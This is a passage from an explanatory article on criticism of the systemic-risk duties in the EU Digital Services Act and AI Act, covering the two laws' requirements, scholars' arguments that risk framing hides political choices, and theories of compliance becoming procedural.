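# Criticism of systemic-risk duties in the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

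## What the two EU laws require

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024 are European Union regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state. The DSA governs online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act governs artificial intelligence, and one of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that products such as chatbots run on. Each law gives a small group of companies an extra duty to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" that their service or model creates. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises that duty under both laws.

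Companies have to assess whether their services harm public debate or "society as a whole", so they must first decide what good public debate or a healthy society is. People disagree about that, whereas an engineer who checks a lift for metal fatigue knows what a failure looks like. Critics object that the laws turn a political question into company paperwork. Defenders reply that no single authority should settle such a question and that an open procedure handles it better. Much of the dispute is about the wording of the two laws.

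### One yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission designates an online platform or search engine as "very large" when it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) counted 25 designated services. Their owners include some of the world's largest companies, such as Meta and Alphabet, and smaller ones that dominate a single market, such as Pornhub. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation.

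Next comes the assessment. Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the formal name of the DSA, obliges these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks in the Union". The risks may come from the design of the service, from its algorithms or from the way people use it. The company must repeat the exercise at least once a year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Every assessment has to cover four groups:

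- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 34 also requires the company to examine its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and handling of data for each group. The company must consider deliberate manipulation of the service by outsiders, and differences between regions and languages.

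If a video platform finds that its algorithm keeps recommending extreme dieting videos to teenagers, it has identified a risk in the fourth group. Article 35 then requires the company to reduce that risk through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures. The law gives examples but does not prescribe any of them for a given case. The platform could change the algorithm, moderate the videos more strictly, or assign more staff and testing to the process. It could probably also argue that removing some of the risk is not worth the cost. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds no indication in either law that a company must mitigate every risk it has identified. The company chooses which risks to address and how, under the Commission's supervision.

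Under Article 37, the company must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to examine whether it has met its duties. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it has not.

Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the results of the risk assessment and a description of the mitigation measures. The company may remove confidential information from the published version, but the Commission gets the full one. Because publication comes after both the assessment and the audit, the public may be reading about the service as it was more than a year earlier.

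The Commission enforces these duties and can investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A board of national regulators advises it. The Commission can also issue guidance, and companies can draw up codes of conduct with its input, so the duties can become more precise over time without a new law. Griffin explains that the DSA's preamble calls on companies to consult affected groups when they assess risks, and that Article 40 gives researchers a way to obtain platform data to study systemic risks.

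### Models with systemic risk under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained core, and a system, which is the product a company builds by adding parts such as a chat window. The Act's systemic-risk duties fall on model providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market.

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain,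 from the model to the companies that build on it and to their customers.

Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A computer cluster performing a billion billion of these per second would take nearly four months to reach that total. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros and said the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Because those models keep advancing, the Commission may raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the legislature.

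A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it must show this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the rest of the AI Act sorts systems into tiers with matching duties, whereas a general-purpose model either has systemic risk or does not.

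For the providers of models with systemic risk, Article 55 sets four duties:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from its development, sale or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI;
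- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Unlike the DSA, Article 55 does not require an independent audit or make the provider publish its risk assessment. Confidentiality rules apply to information that the authorities obtain under the article. The maximum fine is also lower, at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 also does not list the systemic risks a provider should look for. It leaves this to codes of practice under Article 56, which should cover "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks" as well as ways to assess and manage them. The AI Office may invite all model providers and national authorities to help draft the codes, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". The first is the Code of Practice of 2025, and a section below covers the dispute over its list of risks.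 Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, at least until European standards bodies publish a formal standard. Providers that comply with such a standard would be legally presumed to have met the duties it covers.

### Guidelines, amendments and dates

In 2025 the Commission added guidelines on how it interprets the key terms of this chapter. They mainly explain who counts as a provider. For example, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

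An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act in July 2026. It drew attention mainly for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are separate from the duties described here. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks each change against the old wording, shows that the definition of systemic risk, the 10^25 presumption and the Article 55 duties did not change.

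Until July 2026 the Commission could approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, giving it "general validity" across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending text, removes that power on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now consults a board of member state representatives, assesses whether a code is adequate, and publishes its assessment. A provider may rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not provide a safe harbour.

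For general-purpose models the timetable runs as follows, with the later dates as the European Commission gave them in April 2026:

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for model providers begin to apply.
- 27 July 2026: the amendments enter into force.
- 2 August 2026: enforcement begins.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply too.

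The DSA is about two years ahead of the AI Act. Platforms were already working on their first DSA risk assessments in the summer of 2023, so almost all published assessments and audits were done under that law.

### Two notions of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it meant a cascading failure in which one bank collapses, the banks that lent to it follow, and the whole system fails even though most of its parts were sound. A definition that Carey quotes from the financial literature contrasts breakdowns "in an entire system" with breakdowns in single parts. Carey argues that the AI Act departs from this meaning because many of the harms it addresses arise from a model's interaction with society, not from links between models. The Act's phrase about spreading along the value chain keeps some of the older meaning. The DSA keeps less of it, since Article 34 does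 not require a chain of failures.

It is therefore unclear what the word "systemic" adds in the DSA, and the question troubled the companies from the start. In May 2023, two organisations with platform companies among their members held a workshop for outside experts and the providers of 11 of the then 17 very large platforms and both very large search engines. *Unpacking “Systemic Risk” Under the EU’s Digital Service Act* (Sullivan and Pielemeier, 2023) reports that the participants could not agree whether a systemic risk is one that affects a system, such as elections, or one that a system causes, such as a recommendation algorithm. A false rumour that users pass to one another across several platforms shortly before a vote fits the first reading far better than the second.

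The laws also differ in how they define the risks they cover. The DSA has an open list, so companies must cover the four groups but may have to add others. The AI Act has a definition, which looks closed. Palumbo doubts that this makes much difference in practice, because a category that includes negative effects on "society as a whole" can cover almost anything. That seems right about the kinds of harm, but the definition does exclude risks that are not specific to the most capable models. If a small model could do the same damage, a provider can argue that the risk falls outside Article 55, an argument that is not available under the DSA.

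The two laws also use different criteria to decide which companies have these duties. Under the DSA, the criterion is a platform's number of users in the EU, regardless of how simple its technology is or how harmful its design. A platform with 50 million users is covered, while one with 5 million is not. The AI Act's criterion is mainly a model's capability, so a provider can be covered even if it has hardly any customers. However, the number of users is among the criteria by which the Commission may designate a model that has not crossed the threshold.

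Sometimes both laws apply at once, as with the image generator Meta has put inside Instagram and Facebook. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, if a very large platform complies with the DSA's risk duties, a model built into it is presumed to meet the matching duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A recital is a paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The 2026 amendment goes further for AI systems. Its recital 32 describes the DSA's assessment, mitigation and audit duties as "the first point of entry" for assessing AI built into such a platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and it now has sole charge of supervising the providers of these systems under that Act. But it may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

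Because the two laws are linked, weaknesses in a DSA assessment of "civic discourse" can carry over to the AI inside the platform.

### Where the undefined values enter

Some terms in these texts are defined elsewhere. Illegal content is defined by other laws, though these vary between member states, and fundamental rights are defined by a charter and decades of court decisions. The rights category is still very broad. Sullivan and Pielemeier recount that the first DSA proposal focused more narrowly on privacy and freedom of expression. During the negotiations, interest groups had their own rights added to the list, until the DSA came close to requiring a general human rights assessment.

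Griffin notes that "civic discourse" is not an established legal term and that the DSA does not define it. It roughly means the quality of public debate. People with different views of what debate is for may disagree about whether a platform improves it by removing insults, by leaving them up, or by showing people more news and fewer jokes. Participants at the 2023 workshop conceded that methods for measuring risks to civic discourse and elections were among the least developed. The AI Act's terms "society as a whole" and "significant" are similarly unclear, because the Act contains no scale for judging when an effect on society becomes significant.

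Three terms recur in the debate about these gaps. The first, meta-regulation, describes the design of both laws, in which companies manage the risks and the public authority supervises how they do it. In food hygiene, for example, a restaurant writes its own plan for keeping food safe, and an inspector checks the plan and whether the kitchen follows it. This works reasonably well when everyone agrees on what counts as spoiled food.

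Proceduralization means replacing a decision about what is acceptable with a duty to follow and document certain steps. For example, a legislature could ban video platforms from autoplaying clips to children under 13. It would proceduralize the question if it instead required each platform to study how autoplay affects children, choose a response and record its reasons. A platform might still switch autoplay off, but the law would not require it to.

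Depoliticization means presenting a conflict of interests or values as a technical matter, so that people no longer argue over it openly. For example, shopkeepers in a town might want parking on the main street while residents want trees. If the council asks an engineer to "optimise traffic flow", the engineer can do this competently and in good faith, but the residents have lost before the work begins because the task leaves out trees.

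## The argument that calling political questions risks hides the choice

The legal scholar Rachel Griffin thinks that something like the parking dispute happens under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Griffin asks what changes when a law calls a political problem a risk, whereas most scholars who write about these articles accept that platforms create risks and ask whether the new duties will reduce them. In Griffin's view, companies, experts and officials still make political choices, but the choices look like technical findings. That makes them harder to contest, which mostly benefits the companies.

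### What makes something a risk

A risk in the classic sense is a harmful event that may or may not happen. Engineers can estimate, for example, how likely a dam is to burst in a given year and how many houses would flood. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) uses this vocabulary when it requires companies to consider the "severity and probability" of systemic risks.

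Damage to civic discourse, if it occurs, is a gradual and often indirect effect of a platform's normal business, and researchers disagree about its size and causes. Griffin (2024), in *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty, where nobody can estimate the probability, and from ambiguity, where it is unclear what would count as harm. Many of the items in Article 34 are both uncertain and ambiguous. Better data can reduce the uncertainty but cannot settle what people ought to regard as good public debate.

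Griffin therefore calls risks "socially constructed", meaning that people have to decide how to define a harm, what evidence to collect about it and how seriously to take it, and that people with money and good connections have more say in those decisions. The term does not imply that the harms are imaginary. Griffin borrows the science scholar Brian Wynne's term "simple-realist" for the opposite assumption, that risks exist independently of such decisions and experts only have to find them. Griffin reads the DSA as mostly relying on that assumption.

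Child mental health, the subject of several of the Commission's early investigations, shows the problem. Griffin describes how differently people understand the danger:

- Some worry about harmful content, but a feminist critic may mean posts that promote narrow beauty standards, while a homophobic politician may mean information about gay and transgender people.
- Others blame recommendation algorithms and "addictive" design.
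- Others worry that adults who try to shelter children will restrict free expression.

Each view calls for a different measure. A platform could count the harmful posts that teenagers see, the hours they spend scrolling, or the lawful posts it hides from them, and it could do well on one measure and badly on another. Griffin argues that no external standard shows which measure is right.

The argument seems correct about the choice between the views, though evidence can still narrow the dispute. If researchers showed that a feature made children lose an hour of sleep a night, nearly everyone would call that a harm, whatever they thought about free expression. The argument is strongest for civic discourse, where people disagree about the goal itself.

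### Enterprise risk management and the company's own aims

An assessor has to know what should be protected before calling anything a risk. The International Organization for Standardization defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Griffin prefers this definition to the classic one because it makes clear that a risk depends on somebody's goals. Under the DSA, however, the organisation that assesses the risks is a company with its own goals.

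Large companies already manage risks through enterprise risk management, a system for finding and controlling whatever might stop a company from reaching its commercial goals. A supermarket chain, for example, might list theft, spoiled stock and a strike at its warehouse. It would score each risk by likelihood and cost, put a manager in charge of it, and document the controls. It would also accept some theft, because a guard in every aisle would cost more than the stolen goods.

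Griffin and Fornasari (2025), in *Risky business?*, compare the DSA with a 2024 EU directive that requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. Both laws try to adapt enterprise risk management to public purposes. Griffin and Fornasari object that the practice keeps its original logic. Companies use it to find the most profitable balance between the cost of a harm and the cost of preventing it, and almost never to bring a risk down to zero.

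The supermarket's risk managers also never ask whether the town would be better off with a street market. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whose work Griffin draws on, explains that a company's objectives are set outside the risk-management process, which makes the process a poor tool for challenging them. Griffin gives the example of an oil company that reports lower emissions from its drilling. The report can be accurate and still omit that more drilling is incompatible with an effective climate policy.

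Griffin and Fornasari point out that Meta's 2024 risk report for Facebook cites the international standard as a guide, which they take as evidence that this practice has reached the DSA. The citation shows where Meta's method comes from, but it does not prove that Meta assessed dangers to itself instead of dangers to the public. A company could follow the standard's steps with healthy elections as the objective.

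The clearest case is the business model of leading social networks and search engines, which collect data about their users and sell targeted advertising. Many people consider this harmful in itself, because it invades privacy, rewards divisive content, or ranks posts by their value to advertisers. These objections concern fundamental rights and well-being, so they fall within Article 34. But no company is likely to decide to mitigate the risk by closing its main business. Griffin thinks a regulator or an auditor could hardly argue for that either, because risk regulation is based on the assumption that the business will continue. Other critics could accept one platform funded by targeted advertising and object only that all the major ones are. An assessment of a single service cannot address that objection.

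The law goes somewhat further than this suggests. Under recital 88 of the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), companies should consider corrective measures such as "more structurally adapting their advertising systems". Under recital 95, these systems "pose particular risks". Companies therefore have reason to examine how their advertising works, and perhaps to change it substantially. A narrower version of Griffin's point still holds, since the law doesn't require anyone to ask whether public debate should depend on advertising at all.

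Griffin's other case is sexual content, which most major platforms ban for commercial and regulatory reasons. Each company can defend its ban as a way to protect children and privacy, and might present it as a mitigation measure. Adults could go elsewhere if only one platform had a ban, but nearly all of them do, so people lose access to this kind of expression across the major services. Sex workers and LGBTQIA+ people lose the most, partly because platforms enforce the bans too broadly and in discriminatory ways. Even if each company has assessed its own ban carefully, nobody has assessed the combined effect.

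Under Recital 88, companies should cooperate when several platforms share a risk, for example through a code of conduct. Here the harm comes from every platform having the same rule. Cooperation could easily make it worse, because a joint code would probably make the rules more alike.

### Harm as something that happens to the company

Enterprise risk management also affects who gets the blame. A supermarket treats a warehouse strike as something it has to cope with, and enterprise risk management encourages a platform to see harassment the same way. Griffin and Fornasari call this "externalisation", meaning that a company describes harm its own business produces as an outside threat and presents itself as the public's protector.

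Abusive users cause harassment, but it is also a predictable result of connecting millions of strangers and spending too little on safety, and some platforms have features that encourage it. A company that blames its users will ban more of them, but if it accepts that its product is at fault, it has to redesign the product or spend more on moderation. Griffin and Fornasari report that the first DSA risk assessments from Google and Meta relied heavily on the language of "bad actors".

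They find the same pattern in supply chains. A clothing brand may require decent working conditions in its contracts and then impose prices and deadlines that its suppliers can meet only by violating those conditions. The brand can then treat a violation as supplier misconduct that it has to manage, although its own purchasing terms caused the problem.

The DSA does not require companies to blame harm only on users. Article 34 covers risks that stem from the design or functioning of a service, and recital 83 mentions interfaces that may encourage addictive behaviour. Griffin and Fornasari acknowledge the wording of Article 34 but expect companies to prefer blaming users anyway, because the companies write the assessments. This part of the criticism is a prediction about how companies will use their discretion, and a regulator could prove it wrong by rejecting assessments that blame only users.

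### Whose knowledge counts

Griffin argues that risk regulation generally gives authority to technical and scientific knowledge, and so to the people who can produce it or pay for it. Suppose a father is convinced that an app has made his daughter miserable, and a university team has survey data on 5,000 teenagers. A company assessing risks can readily use the survey, but it has no obvious place for the father's judgement about how children ought to grow up. Anyone who wants to dispute an assessment has an incentive to argue in technical and scientific terms too.

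The language of human rights sounds more political, but Griffin thinks it has much the same effect. To make a convincing claim about rights, a group needs people who know treaties and court decisions, and small organisations often cannot afford to hire them.

In Griffin's account, regulators also treat disagreement as a lack of information. They often praise civil society groups for supplying "evidence" but seldom for holding different political views. Griffin finds the same attitude in recital 90, which advises companies to consult the groups most affected by "the risks", as if somebody had already decided what those are.

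The full sentence in the Council of the EU text is broader, referring to the groups most affected by the risks "and the measures they take", which would include people whose posts a platform removes by mistake. Under the recital, representatives of users and affected groups should also take part while the company carries out the assessment. Someone who rejects the company's idea of a risk could therefore say so early. But the recital adds "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is.

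*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2025) argues that expert communities can settle what the law means without a vote, using disinformation as its example. Articles 34 and 35 never mention the word, and the preamble gives it only as an example. But officials, researchers and campaigners came to treat it as one of the main systemic risks, and in February 2025 a code on disinformation became the first official code of conduct under the DSA. Meanwhile, scholars still disagreed about how common false information is, whether it changes political behaviour and whether fact-checking helps.

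Griffin adds that the focus on disinformation can be convenient for people in power. If many citizens distrust politicians and newspapers, experts can study how false posts cause the distrust, and nobody has to ask whether the citizens have good reasons for it. False posts and good reasons may each explain part of the distrust, but a platform's risk assessment is suited to examining only the false posts.

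### A filter and a missing weight

The DSA refers to public health and public security as if the public had a single interest, but a measure usually helps some people at the expense of others. Griffin argues that there is no apolitical way to evaluate, for example, a measure that makes political disinformation less visible but also suppresses independent news and commentary.

An invented example with numbers shows why. Before an election, a platform has 1,000 false posts about the candidates. A filter removes 900 of them, and it also removes 300 lawful political posts by mistake. To decide whether the filter is worth using, someone has to say how bad a wrongly removed post is compared with a false post that stays up. Call this weight *w*. The filter's net benefit is then:

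900 − 300 × *w*

If a wrongly removed post counts the same as a false one, *w* is 1, the result is 600 and the filter passes. If it counts four times as much, the platform must weigh 900 against 1,200, and the filter fails. The filter breaks even when *w* is 3. Engineers can measure the 900 and the 300, but they can't measure *w*, because it expresses how much someone values free political speech compared with a debate with fewer falsehoods.

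Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does not set weights for different harms, but it requires platforms to consider severity, and rating severity involves choosing a weight. An employee who rates wrongful removals as a "minor" harm rather than a "major" one has given them a lower weight, but someone who reads the finished report may see only the rating.

The totals also don't show who is affected. If 250 of the 300 lawful posts came from supporters of one small party, the calculation would stay the same, but that party would have good reason to object. Griffin similarly criticises standard measures of bias in content moderation for not accounting for the greater damage a mistaken removal does to someone in a precarious economic position.

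A defender of the DSA can answer that the law provides a way to weigh these things. Article 35 requires mitigation measures to be proportionate, and courts routinely use proportionality to settle conflicts between rights. They usually consider whether a measure suits its aim, whether a milder measure would achieve it equally well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit.

The test does rule out some bad filters without requiring anyone to take a political position. If the engineers can build a version that also removes 900 false posts but only 200 lawful ones, the original filter fails whatever the weight is, because the alternative does the same good with less harm.

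Suppose instead that the only milder version removes 500 false posts and 50 lawful ones. It is gentler but also less effective, so a court cannot say that it achieves the aim equally well. The comparison then depends on the weight:

| Weight of one wrongly removed post | Original filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 450 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | −300 | 300 |

The original filter is better at a weight of 1. The milder one is better above 1.6, although the original still does more good than harm until the weight reaches 3. The only remaining question is whether the burden is excessive, and answering it requires choosing a weight.

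Under Recitals 86 and 90 in the Council of the EU text, companies should pay particular attention to freedom of expression. This suggests a weight above 1 for wrongful removals, but gives no reason to prefer 2 over 4. Recital 86 also mentions the company's economic capacity, which has nothing to do with how bad a wrongful removal is.

Griffin argues that nobody can judge whether a measure is proportionate or effective without agreeing on its goal, and the DSA leaves the goal open. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, supports the DSA's approach but partly agrees with Griffin. Eder argues that neither fundamental rights nor expertise gives a practical and legitimate basis for making the duties concrete.

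Courts balance rights without a formula by comparing each new case with earlier ones, and over many judgments the range of acceptable answers narrows. The same could happen with risk assessments, but only if enough disputes about them reach a court.

A company could also disclose how it weighs the two errors, for example by writing in its report that it considers one wrongly removed political post as bad as four false ones. The risk assessment would then have exposed the choice, and parties and journalists could attack it. However, Article 42 does not require such a statement, and a company that wants to avoid an argument has little reason to volunteer one.

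### Palumbo's "quasi-regulatory" power

When a platform decides how much weight to give competing interests, it makes a decision that people normally expect from a legislature. Palumbo calls this power "quasi-regulatory" and says companies hold it under both the DSA and the AI Act. They must interpret undefined values such as civic discourse, and may also have to decide whether to restrict other people's rights to fulfil a legal duty. For example, a platform that hides lawful disinformation weighs its users' freedom of expression against election integrity and its own freedom to do business, and it needs no other law to authorise the restriction.

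The Commission can influence these decisions before and after the company makes them, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a rule came from the company or from the authority. (The danger that governments will use this to control speech is a separate argument.)

Palumbo considers the combination new in EU law. Earlier laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, already made companies assess risks to fundamental rights, but courts had given those rights a legal meaning. Those laws also asked companies to protect rights, not to decide whether restricting a right was justified. The closest precedent Palumbo finds for a vague value is a directive on environmental impact assessments, which mentions "cultural heritage". The directive lists it next to "material assets", so Palumbo takes it to mean things like monuments.

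Palumbo thinks lawyers need to examine whether a decision about civic discourse is a political choice in the sense of *Meroni*, a constitutional principle that reserves such choices for the legislature. The principle began with a 1950s judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that European institutions can hand to outside bodies, and later cases developed it. Palumbo does not claim that the DSA or the AI Act breaks this rule.

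Palumbo points out an important weakness in the thesis. No European court had confirmed that Article 35 can oblige a platform to restrict lawful speech. The legal scholar Martin Husovec argues that the article cannot require new restrictions aimed at particular content. If he is right, a platform that hides lawful posts is still making its own business decision, as platforms did before the DSA. But the practical difference may be small. Palumbo notes that large platforms, including Meta in its 2024 report on Facebook, already report restrictions on lawful content as mitigation measures.

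The thesis is also less developed for the AI Act, since most of Palumbo's detailed examples concern platforms. A provider could make a similar choice by training its model to refuse questions about election candidates, which would affect users of any product built on the model. But the AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, so its legal duties require providers to make fewer such decisions.

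### Whether other kinds of law avoid the problem

Legal decisions often involve unstated trade-offs. A parliament that sets a speed limit trades lives against travel time without stating in the law how much weight it gives each. A judge who decides what "reasonable care" means also settles a contested question. Griffin accepts that even rules on pollution and chemicals rest on political choices about evidence and about who should bear the harm, though in those fields people at least agree that cancer is bad.

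The difference is who makes the choice and how other people can object to it. Voters can remove a parliament, and a judge hears both sides and gives reasons in public. A platform's risk team works for the platform and publishes its results long after making the decision. Griffin's argument is more convincing as a complaint about this arrangement than about the word "risk", because the same people would be choosing the same weights even if the DSA had told companies to "balance fundamental rights" and never mentioned risk.

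The legislature also probably could not have made the choice itself. Griffin describes the DSA's vagueness as partly "constructive ambiguity". Politicians who disagreed about what was wrong with platforms could still agree that platforms posed risks. They might not have passed anything if they had needed to agree on how much a wrongly removed post matters.

Griffin and Fornasari draw a more radical conclusion. They see risk duties as a way for legislators to respond to public anger about large companies without restricting them much. Writing in late 2025, when business groups were pressing the EU to weaken its regulations, they advise opponents of that campaign not to focus on strengthening the DSA's risk duties. They want a political movement for structural economic reform, meaning changes to the conditions in which the companies operate.

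They say little about which reforms they have in mind, so the proposal is hard to compare with the DSA. A ban on targeted advertising would probably reduce the incentive to promote divisive posts. Breaking up the largest companies would give people who dislike one platform's rules more alternatives, which would help with the sexual content problem. But a smaller platform without advertising would still have to decide whether to use the filter. Somebody has to choose the weight even after structural reform, though reform can change who chooses it and under what commercial pressure.

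Griffin was more cautious a few months earlier. Though "generally sympathetic" to the view that risk duties help to legitimise harmful business models, Griffin observes that the objection applies to every law that regulates corporate platforms instead of dismantling them. Such laws can still limit corporate power or create opportunities to challenge it.

### Room for dispute

*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* concedes that risk language cannot shut down disagreement altogether, and describes one way critics can use it. An organisation that believes a platform wrongly removes posts in a minority language can argue that the platform has mismanaged a risk to freedom of expression and should be fined. Harm to the speakers then becomes a financial danger to the company, the kind that enterprise risk management is good at detecting. If critics can use risk language in this way,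 the DSA hides political choices less completely than the strongest version of the argument implies.

Courts may also have to decide in public what Article 34 covers, because researchers can sue a platform that refuses them data under Article 40 on the grounds that their topic is not a systemic risk. Griffin and Fornasari argue that researchers who win such a case can establish that companies must consider a certain risk, but the companies remain free to decide how to measure it. In the filter example, a court could require the platform to consider wrongful removals, but the platform would still decide how much weight to give them.

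For *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin (2026) held a workshop in Paris in April 2025 with 14 people from campaign groups, research, journalism and a content moderators' union, and also conducted 21 interviews. The participants generally felt that there was ample opportunity to influence how "systemic risk" is understood, because the law was so new. They expected the opportunity to shrink with time, and thought the political situation around the US administration was already reducing it.

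The study describes six ways of exerting influence, from publishing research to complaining to regulators. Participants considered lobbying the platforms the least useful, and many thought strategic litigation was among the most promising. This fits Griffin's claim that companies are a poor place to dispute political choices. It also suggests that the DSA has opened other places to dispute them, at least for people who have access.

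Correia de Carvalho and Griffin found that some groups lacked the money to travel to consultations or do research, and that others lacked contacts in Brussels. Some groups got a meeting but were less likely to be heard because their concerns did not match the regulators' priorities. The study was small and its participants already did work relevant to the DSA, so it cannot show how many people were affected by a platform's choices but never realised they could object through a risk assessment.

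## The argument that self-assessment and audits put procedure before substance

Even if everyone agreed on what good public debate is, someone would still have to check whether a platform harms it. Under the DSA, the platform assesses itself, hires an auditor to examine its work, and reports to the Commission. Critics expect companies to become good at producing assessments, policies and audit trails whether or not their services become safer, which Griffin calls "cosmetic compliance".

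Ordinary commercial pressure could lead companies to put procedure before substance, because some of the risks, measurements and responses they could choose cost much less than others. Griffin's example is that a compliance team can reword a content policy fairly cheaply, while improving automated moderation takes the time of expensive engineers. A company can also relabel what it already does. Many platforms have "brand safety" tools that suppress posts advertisers dislike, and a platform could present them as protection for children.

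This can happen without bad faith, because compliance staff work with databases the company built for business purposes and need help from teams with revenue targets. Article 41 of the DSA is meant to protect these staff by requiring a compliance department independent of the company's operations. Griffin sees an advantage in this, but also a danger that the rest of the company will ignore the department's advice.

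Four ideas from other fields explain in more detail how procedure can displace substance.

### Guarding against blame

Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, begins with financial auditing. The primary risk in an audit is that a company's accounts are materially wrong. As audit firms developed their methods from the 1980s onwards, they also began to consider a secondary risk, that the auditor would lose money or reputation if something went wrong. Auditors address the primary risk by checking whether the accounts are right, and the secondary risk by keeping a file that shows the audit followed the proper steps. The same work often serves both purposes, but time spent on the file can leave less time for checking the accounts.

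Power argues that this "secondary risk management" has spread well beyond accounting. University staff, for example, write blander references for students than they used to because a frank one could cause trouble, so employers learn less from references and hire consultants to investigate applicants. Since each referee is behaving sensibly, Power blames the system rather than individual professionals, and doubts that changing liability law would help much.

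This is a persuasive account of an incentive, but Power did not measure how common the behaviour is. The lecture draws partly on what Power calls an "impressionistic" reading of 20 years of accountancy magazines. In a later essay, *Artefacts of risk management*, Power describes practitioners as sometimes resisting the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes giving in to it.

Griffin applies the idea to the DSA. In the earlier dieting-video example, the primary risk is the harm to teenagers, and the secondary risk is that the Commission fines the platform for assessing that harm badly. How far the two risks diverge depends largely on what the Commission punishes. If it fines companies for incomplete documents, they will write longer ones, but if it fines them for leaving a harmful feature in place, a manager who only wants to avoid blame has a reason to remove it.

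Power predicted that reports by auditors and others would become standardised, with "defensive, uninformative wording". Risk assessments that grew more alike and more guarded each year would support the theory, especially if compliance spending rose while the harms stayed the same. Evidence that companies had stopped studying a problem because the results might be used against them would also support it. A company that published embarrassing findings and gave up revenue to fix the problem, before any regulator asked, would be evidence against it.

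### How a company's practice becomes the legal standard

Secondary risk management describes what happens inside an organisation. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity explains why courts and regulators might accept the result.

Edelman developed it from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers which internal procedures to set up. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices. As these became common, lawyers and judges began to treat their existence as a sign that an employer obeyed the law, so employers had helped to define what the law required of them.

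Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database, and law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 types of workplace policy and procedure. They counted a judge as "deferring" only if the judge used a procedure as evidence that there was no discrimination without even briefly examining whether the procedure was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not.

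In one of their examples, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and the policy did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company anyway, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, by contrast, a company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives. The court examined the rule, saw that the company had often not applied it to men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman.

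Deference became more common over time. In the trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it appeared in none of the sampled opinions before 1980 but in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

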